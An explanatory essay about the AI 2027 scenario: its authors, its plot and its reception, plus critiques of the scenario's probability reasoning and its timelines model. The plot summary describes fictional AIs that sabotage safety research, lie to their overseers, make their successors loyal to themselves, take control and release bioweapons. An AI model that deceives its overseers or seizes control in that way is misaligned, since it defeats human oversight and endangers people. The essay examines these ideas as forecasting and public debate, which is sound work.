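# AI 2027 as public outreach, and the dispute over arguing through scenarios

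## What is AI 2027, and what was it meant to do?

AI 2027 is a scenario that describes, month by month, one way superhuman AI could arrive. The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published it as a free website on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI becomes good enough at AI research to set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next. Within a year AI goes from replacing programmers to superintelligence, meaning that it far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI with goals its developers never intended kills almost everyone. In the other, the developers slow down in time and keep control. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the scenario as their best guess about a change they expected to have more impact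 than the Industrial Revolution.

### The authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. He publicly quit in 2024 over safety concerns and called for more transparency from the leading AI companies. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time and produced the forecasts of computing power and security.

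Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined as a volunteer to make the text engaging. In August 2026, Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last, and was probably a very large contributor to its success. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) took no credit for the forecast and hoped that his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo.

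Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster, mostly because of one essay, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). It appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and told the story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it for a workshop on short future histories. He began with a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on, rather than choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as he complained most storytellers do.

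Much of the essay came true. He predicted models that would cost over $100 million to train and soon earn the money back, a fight between the US and China over chips, a shift around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and useful AI assistants in 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in an interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and found the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

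Some of his predictions were wrong. He expected the US to restrict chip exports in 2024, but it did so in 2022. AI learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, three years earlier than he predicted. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it got worse. His largest error was political. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to have split the internet by 2026 into separate ideological territories, each with its own software. He conceded to Collier that he was probably just wrong about this.

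So the record is better on technology than on how societies react to it, though the chip controls are an exception. The second half of AI 2027 depends heavily on how governments and publics react. Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years, and that AI 2027 covers more technological transitions than the essay did, which should make it harder to get right.

### The plot

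The story follows OpenBrain, an American company invented to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, bungle simple errands but start to save programmers hours of work. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could without AI. China, short of chips, pools its best researchers and much of its computing power behind DeepCent. By the end of 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

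In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and from then on China is only months behind. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than the best human engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English, so the staff lose their easiest way of following its thinking. By June the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. By September, with Agent-4, it makes a year of progress every week, and the human researchers can barely follow.

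Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas, so it wants to continue its research and gain influence, with no concern for what people want. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The evidence against it is suggestive but circumstantial. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when noise is added to them, as if the model had been sabotaging the work, and probes of its internals repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and takeover.

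In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. Amid a public backlash, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes, and the reader chooses which ending to read.

In the race ending, the vote is 6–4 in favour of continuing. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals and soon advises most senior officials in Washington. In 2028, AI-run factories produce robots, reaching a million a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace between their countries under which a single new AI replaces both existing AIs. Neither government realises that the new AI serves the two old ones. In mid-2030, the new AI releases biological weapons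 that kill almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It goes back to a weaker design that reasons in readable English and builds a series of safer models, while the president gives it most of its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and is on the humans' side, though the staff cannot be sure of that at the time. The superintelligence makes a deal with China's misaligned AI that gives the Chinese AI resources in space. Poverty ends, protests bring down the Chinese government and people begin to settle the solar system. Even in this ending, a committee of executives and officials controls the AI, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

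### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Using the method of the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, asked themselves "what would happen next", wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, many times.

The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in writing the scenario. In these, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of AGI, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, just after the theft of the AI model's weights, because the team considers this the last period "anywhere close to a robust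 prediction", according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. In some games the governments cede power to the company, in others China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The published plot is one of many that the team had seen played out.

More than 100 people commented on drafts. The acknowledgements list Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who publicly recommended the scenario, but also Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, so being listed does not imply agreement.

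The AI 2027 website shows a panel of forecasts beside the story that changes as the reader scrolls, with figures such as OpenBrain's revenue ($35 billion in 2026) and AI's share of American electricity. Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once coding is automated, the goals AIs might develop, and security. Lifland said on AXRP that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the story. He said the work on timelines and speed came late, when moving events by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and mainly explained reasoning the authors already had. The faults critics later found in the timelines model therefore matter less to the story than they would if the model had generated it.

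### What the authors wanted from it

AI 2027 states on its front page, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It was also meant to give people something definite to disagree with. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Kokotajlo told Collier that people who argue in abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" often talk past each other, and would do so less if each wrote down a story. Writing one also tests the author's own beliefs, since a future that seemed likely in outline may turn out to have plot holes.

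The team also wanted a wide audience. Lifland said on AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Alexander hoped at the launch that AI 2027 would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. It did reach a wide audience, and Axios' *First look* (2026) noted that Vice President JD Vance was among the readers.

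Every detail added to a story makes it more vivid but is also another chance for it to be wrong. Before the launch, the AI Futures Project said on its website that any forecast so specific would "inevitably be inaccurate". Lifland said the team compromised by writing roughly what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and picking something definite for the rest, even where they thought it improbable. For example, he recalled giving the particular goals they assigned to the AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

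AI 2027 also could not simply follow the most likely event at every step, because the story would come out too calm. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. Any single month will most likely pass without such an event, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought in hindsight that the scenario probably had too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to attack.

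*AI 2027* carries the disclaimer "not a recommendation or exhortation" on its front page, and repeats the point just before the committee's vote and again after the slowdown ending. The passage before the vote does call slowing down the better choice. But *AI 2027* does not endorse the rest of the slowdown branch as a plan, because it relies on optimistic assumptions about the technical problem and a fair amount of luck. The team's actual recommendation came in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo presents that work as a proposal and not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

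The team found the race ending more plausible, but Lifland gave several reasons for writing a second one. They thought it useful to work out what success would look like. They worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were, and they thought two endings would appeal to a wider range of readers. They tried for some time to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but could not produce one that seemed realistic to them.

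### Modal year and median year

The year in the title is easy to misread. A forecaster's modal year is the single year they think most likely. Their median year is the one by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. An invented forecast for the arrival of AGI shows how far apart the two can be:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
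| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, assuming that the remaining 45% is spread thinly over many years. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can arrive decades later than expected but no earlier than today.

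*AI 2027* places the arrival of AI that could do the work of the best human coders in March 2027. According to a box in the text, the authors' modal years for this milestone ran from 2027 to 2028, and their medians from 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had been 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander disclosed this on launch day, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because it would be "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about four chances in five of moving more slowly. In the scenario's first footnote, the authors also said that it depicted something like their mode. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a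 note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

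## Whom did AI 2027 reach, and what did they take from it?

By Kokotajlo and colleagues' own count, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later retold the story in a YouTube video that drew millions of views. Many people therefore know AI 2027 only from a video or an interview, and the team thinks they miss a good deal. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched their next scenario, *AI 2040*, they remarked that, as with AI 2027, "summaries don't really do it justice", because the point was to work things out step by step.

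These figures measure visits and views. It would take a survey of readers to learn how many visitors finished the 71-page text and how many changed their minds.

Kokotajlo discussed AI 2027 both on Hard Fork, the New York Times' technology podcast, and with Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-show host. He and Lifland spoke to Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and Maria Konnikova, a writer and professional poker player, discussed the scenario on their own podcast. They disagreed mostly about whether AI could manipulate people as well as AI 2027 seemed to suggest.

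Kokotajlo and colleagues did not expect this attention to turn into widespread public alarm. They forecast in AI 2027 that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. They defended the low figure by pointing out that climate change, which worries many people, had just scored 1% in the same poll.

### The Douthat interview

Six weeks after the launch, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the newspaper's general audience in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. He greeted Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". The headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

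Kokotajlo corrected the date within minutes, saying he now thought 2028 was more likely. Douthat joked about "an extra year of human civilization". People who saw only the headline missed this caveat.

Coverage in a mass outlet still included most of the argument. Kokotajlo explained that AI companies cannot easily tell an AI that follows their rules from one that pretends to. He compared the AI to a call centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. He also warned that whoever controls an army of superintelligences would no longer depend on the public for wealth or military strength, which could end democracy even if the AIs obeyed.

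Douthat mainly doubted that AI could change the physical world so quickly. A superintelligence might design a robot plumber overnight, but building the factories would still require land and supply chains, which people control. He guessed that getting from the design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He said the US had converted car factories to make bombers in a couple of years during the Second World War, and superintelligences might manage a similar conversion in six months if governments cut the red tape. He thought governments would, for fear of China. The two therefore disagreed partly about politics, the area where Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had been weakest.

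Douthat also doubted that warnings of this kind could work. He said that "human beings are just really bad at regulating against problems" they have not yet experienced in some profound way, however many papers and arguments they read. He suggested that supporters of regulation might have to hope for a smaller disaster first. Kokotajlo agreed that people regulate better after harsh experience, and said this was part of what made the situation frightening, because with misaligned AI "by the time it's already happened, it's too late". He had some hope that researchers could learn from minor failures, such as chatbots caught lying, but he did not expect such failures to prompt a government to act.

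Douthat's own reaction slightly supports his view. He said reading AI 2027 gave him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts", after which his job and children let him set it aside.

### What JD Vance took from it

Six days later, on 21 May 2025, the Times published Douthat's interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had prophesied imminent doom from AI, and asked how much Vance worried about AI's downsides. Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He had not listened to the podcast and did not name AI 2027, but the guest was Kokotajlo, so there is little doubt that he meant that paper.

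The rest of the answer drew little on the scenario. Vance expected AI to make workers more productive, and gave the example of bank tellers, who are more numerous today than when the cash machine arrived. Douthat said this implied fairly slow change, and Vance agreed. Vance worried about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world with "no cybersecurity" in which nobody's bank account is safe, but he did not mention AI that pursues its own goals.

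Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He asked whether the People's Republic of China (PRC) would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI." He added that the US government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would.

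In AI 2027, the officials who want to keep using Agent-4 make much the same argument, that DeepCent is only two months behind. Vance could have picked up the argument there, but he did not need the scenario for it. He had given his first major policy speech as vice president at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared. Fortune (2025) described the administration's approach at the time as hands-off and noted that the US did not sign a declaration on responsible AI signed by more than 60 countries, including China.

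His later remarks mix alarm with dismissal. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own, worried him enough that he raised it with the heads of the largest AI companies. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that he warned them such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and said, "We all need to work together on this." The administration also began getting involved in how companies release new models.

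But in September 2026 Vance opposed slowing AI down. He told Americans they "should not be scared" and called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the US ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*). On 29 September the White House launched an executive order on AI and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vance praising cooperation with the companies as an alternative to regulating them.

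That week he also rejected the idea that AI could become a "Skynet", the machine that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, though he repeated his warning about cyberattacks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). Days later he compared both the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to Covid-19, as the Russian newspaper Ведомости reported in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). So sixteen months after he said he had read AI 2027, Vance took AI-assisted hacking seriously but dismissed the paper's central danger, an AI takeover.

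Nobody has shown that the scenario led to any official decision. The clearest shift in White House policy followed a real model with a demonstrated ability to do harm, which fits Douthat's remark about regulation.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were racing to hand AI research over to AIs, which is also the turning point of the scenario. He asked for far more transparency, and for the companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to something like 10%. His five-minute statement did not mention AI 2027 and relied instead on a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scenario may have helped to get him invited, but so may his resignation from OpenAI and the attack.

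### Did it teach rivalry with China?

The critic SE Gyges took the exchange about a pause as evidence that AI 2027 had backfired. Gyges argued that readers treat the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and draw a lesson about competition with China. Most of the text describes an arms race in the style of a techno-thriller, which Gyges thought obscured the safety problem. In Gyges's view, if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely.

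Gyges also thought the story flattered OpenAI, the obvious model for OpenBrain. The other American companies get little attention. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain receives their computing power, a transfer Gyges compared to an OpenAI business plan. China's AI is misaligned in both endings and only the American AI ever turns out well, so safety and American victory come to look like the same goal.

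Commenters disagreed. One replied that Washington had been preoccupied with Chinese competition for over a decade and that "we must beat China" was its default response to any new technology. This commenter therefore thought that a vice president not dismissing a pause out of hand was a remarkable result for a single piece of writing. Gyges answered that once policymakers see the choice as pausing or beating China, they will always choose to beat China. Another commenter noted that China never slows down in either of the scenario's endings, and that humanity's fate depends on whether the Americans do.

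The commenters are right about the origin of the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But the commenters give Vance too much credit. Douthat brought up the pause and mentioned the arms race in his question, and Vance said only that he did not know.

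The plot of AI 2027 also supports Gyges less than its tone does. Keeping the lead does not save the US in the race ending, and the US stays ahead of China in the slowdown ending even though it slows down unilaterally, so the story contains one possible answer to Vance's question. But a reader could easily remember the stolen weights and the two-month lead instead.

The charge of flattery is weaker. OpenBrain's leaders nearly lose control of their AI in one ending and do lose it in the other. Kokotajlo has also described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, which reflects badly on the company doing the lobbying. Still, Gyges has a point about the slowdown ending, because the story's only happy outcome heavily favours one American company.

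### How Chinese-language media told the story

Some Chinese readers made the same complaint as Gyges, while others saw accounts of AI 2027 that left out the race between the US and China. Researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs for discussion of the scenario, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025, and found this omission in four of the nine items they examined in detail.

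The most prominent of the four was an article that appeared within a day of the launch and ran on Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Its headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The timeline ran from the most expensive AI in the world in late 2025 to an AI consolidating its power in December 2027, but left out every event involving China. For example, it included the birth of Agent-2 in an algorithmic breakthrough in March 2027 but not its theft by Chinese spies.

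On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of the three-hour Patel interview with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt stopped before the sections on China and misalignment. A blogger on Tencent News left out the US-China rivalry but kept the line in which China "wakes up" to AI in mid-2026, and asked whether China hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule. The most faithful short retelling was a post that included the stolen model and Taiwan but called AI 2027 science fiction, and it had 24 views after two weeks.

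The reaction was different on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread on AI 2027 gathered more than 36 answers and about 155,000 views. Many respondents seem to have read the English original. They argued about whether the dates were plausible and how hard it would be to control the AI it describes, but a recurring complaint was that AI 2027 cast China as the villain. Some suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy. This lends some support to Gyges, since Chinese readers noticed that portrayal too.

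The evidence is thin. It covers only a few days, and apart from the Zhihu thread and the two news sites, whose readership is unknown, hardly anyone saw the items. The researchers also could not tell whether a cautious writer, an editor, or an official had removed China from the story. The AI 2027 website itself remained accessible in China without special software, even though its slowdown ending has protesters bringing down the government.

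### What specialists did with it

AI 2027 had asked for disagreement about particular events, and several readers offered it in the first weeks. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated both China's chances of catching up and public anger at AIs that can hack on their own. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, expected several American companies to race each other and doubted that one would get far ahead. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI progress tends to slow itself down as the companies become corporate suppliers and the public turns against them. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that in their scenario the decisive year happens mostly out of public view, before such effects can build up.

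Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out an apparent plot hole in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's staff are about to catch Agent-4, which is clever enough to see this coming but does nothing. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered the objection before publication. He suggested that an AI that excels at research might be bad at office politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of its decision. If Agent-4 could talk its way out, he said, the result would be the race ending. He thus largely conceded that the slowdown ending depends on luck. An abstract argument about whether AI can be controlled would not have shown this problem so clearly.

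Sceptics also bet against the scenario's forecasts. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that no AI would be a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet $800 to win $100 that by April 2028, AI 2027 would have proved less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

Full alternative scenarios were rarer. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, an early one by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that this could happen. Each shock is unlikely by itself, but at least one will probably occur, as with Lifland's extraordinary events.

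In August 2026, Lifland said on AXRP that the response had been mostly positive, and at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was pleased that some people who thought the scenario was wrong still considered it worth reading. He thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon, but more of them than he had expected fixed on the year 2027. He was most disappointed that so much attention had led to so little good work building on the scenario. The alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped.

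He was more positive about newcomers. He thought people who enter AI safety because of AI 2027 probably have a clearer picture of the threat than they would have had by another route, though he qualified this with a "maybe".

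## Does a vivid, detailed story mislead its readers?

A detailed story can give newcomers a clearer picture of the threat, as Lifland hopes, and still leave them too sure that events will follow it. The worry rests on a rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, because the probability of B given A is at most 1. "China steals an American model and superhuman AI arrives in 2027" is therefore no more likely than "superhuman AI arrives in 2027". But the longer version may sound more believable, because the theft helps explain why superhuman AI would arrive so soon. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination more probable than one of its parts.

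The people most worried about AI have long known that vivid detail can mislead. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, interrupts a futurist who is predicting an arms race and asks, "how do you know it will be China?"

### Experiments with detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for the fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability of a bare outcome in the following year. The other estimated the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers gave a similar task to 245 students in Canada. The averages, which are geometric means, were:

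| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

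In each case, people gave the higher estimate to the version that included the cause, though it cannot be the more probable of the two. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate for the cause and effect together.

The detail may have helped the forecasters. Each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded some of a route to a crisis that the other group had overlooked. Similarly, a reader whose estimate goes up after reading AI 2027 may have been misled by the detail, or may have learned of a danger they had never considered.

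Other experiments in the paper do show individuals contradicting themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the combination the higher figure. When the researchers asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, the share dropped to 25%, and to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

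People make the error less often when they have to count the parts. AI 2027 gives its readers little help of this kind, because the panel beside the story tracks quantities such as revenue, not the probability of each event. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that a scenario does not show which parts its authors are confident about. The team points out that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

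Nobody appears to have tested how AI 2027 affects readers' estimates, and experiments on related material have had mixed results. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about their own lives under different policy futures. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, the risks felt closer to these people than to people who read an expert's short account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. This fits Lifland's view that a story makes a danger feel more real. But a risk can feel close without seeming more probable, and AI 2027 is more like the expert's account than the personal stories, since it is the same for every reader.

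A near date alone seems to do little to alarm readers. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which some people read that job-threatening AI was imminent and others read that it was a long way off. The first group was not significantly more alarmed than the second.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The event was a talk and a discussion, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stories.

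*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes the experiment closest in subject to AI 2027. In it, only 42 people, from a Telegram channel linked to the forum LessWrong, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half of them first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. The tentative finding was that imagining this raised their estimates. If it holds up, a frightening story about a race can make people think cooperation is more likely.

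### How much do the details cost?

A story with many steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If it has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is 12%. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus did the same calculation in 2025 with far lower probabilities. He supposed that the story needed eight critical steps with a 5% chance each, which he considered generous, and got about 1 in 26 billion.

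Marcus assumed for simplicity that the steps were independent, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 99% chance, and if it is hard, each has an 81% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.81¹⁰, which is about 51%.

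Lifland argued on AXRP that the main technical steps in AI 2027 are correlated. If companies automate coding within a year, they will have needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the steps from there to superintelligence will probably need less too.

Marcus also treated a late step as a failed one. He wrote that a late step would push back the rest of the story, but he used the product of the steps' probabilities to dismiss any chance of such an ending within a decade. A probability of 5% also looks far too low for the early steps. According to figures from Lifland and his host, the length of coding tasks that AIs complete half the time grew in about a year from two hours of human work to 14.

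Many of the story's details could be wrong without changing the outcome. The month in which spies steal Agent-2 matters little. Lifland gave only a 10% or 20% chance that the AIs would have the exact goals described, but those may not matter much either. The authors guessed that the AIs would come to value things like influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, for their own sake. AIs with a different goal that conflicted with what people want could produce much the same plot.

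Different routes can also lead to the same outcome. Lifland considered the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them, and the biological weapon was just the mechanism the authors picked.

This defence works better for the claim that AIs take control than for the deaths, the part of the story readers are most likely to remember. Later in the same interview, Lifland put the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans, even if they took over, at less than 50%, and recalled that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought it would take the AIs very little to keep people alive, and that they might care about humans just enough to do so.

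A story made of likely steps also leaves out delays, such as the market crash, Taiwan conflict and public protests in Yitzi's alternative scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of such delays is part of the reason the team's median years were later than the dates in the story. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour the success of a plan over its failure, which "can occur in many unlikely ways". Readers who take the plot of AI 2027 as the team's forecast will therefore expect events too early, even if the story is soberly written.

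### The charge of false rigour

Marcus admired the writing and most of the intention behind it, but complained that AI 2027 was "written like a thriller" and "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and citations. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified literary techniques that he thought hid gaps in the argument. For example, readers learn that Agent-3 exists partly from a briefing to the president, so the authors don't have to explain how anyone built it. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because data centres produce artificial training data day and night. Marcus objected that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knew how to do it for questions such as how a tariff would affect the world economy.

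Marcus also objected that AI 2027 contained no serious analysis of other futures and gave no probabilities for the steps in its story. He found the timelines supplement thoughtful, but pointed out that it supported only one part of the plot, the arrival of superhuman coding, and showed only that this could happen by 2027. Only one of the supplement's three forecasts gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance of arriving by then. Like Gyges, Marcus feared that the story would fuel the race with China, and he thought it would also help AI companies raise money.

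The authors published their reasoning in a supplement, but most visitors probably never opened it. For them, the graphs served mainly as a sign that someone had done the calculations. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal checked those calculations.

### The timelines model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The simpler of the two models published with AI 2027 extended the trend until AI became a superhuman coder. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes, at which AIs succeeded 80% of the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The authors gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

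The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.645 months and so on without end. But their sum is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

| Doublings | Length of task | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 8.6 |
| 10 | About 6 weeks of work | 29.3 |
| 20 | About 130 years of work | 39.5 |
| Infinitely many | Unlimited | 45 |

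Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten times as long as the first one, and the starting point doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. The table leaves out another part of the model, in which AI speeds up research and brings the date even closer.

Peter Johnson had made the same point within weeks of the launch. He said that on this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. He changed the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a difference of about 36 doublings, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, because in other runs the doublings do not get shorter.

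Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that they implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but replied that nobody should apply it to a sloth, whose progress would not be speeding up. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, argues more precisely that a much weaker AI would also need longer for its next doubling, so anyone who lowers the starting point should lengthen the first doubling too, which moves the whole curve later.

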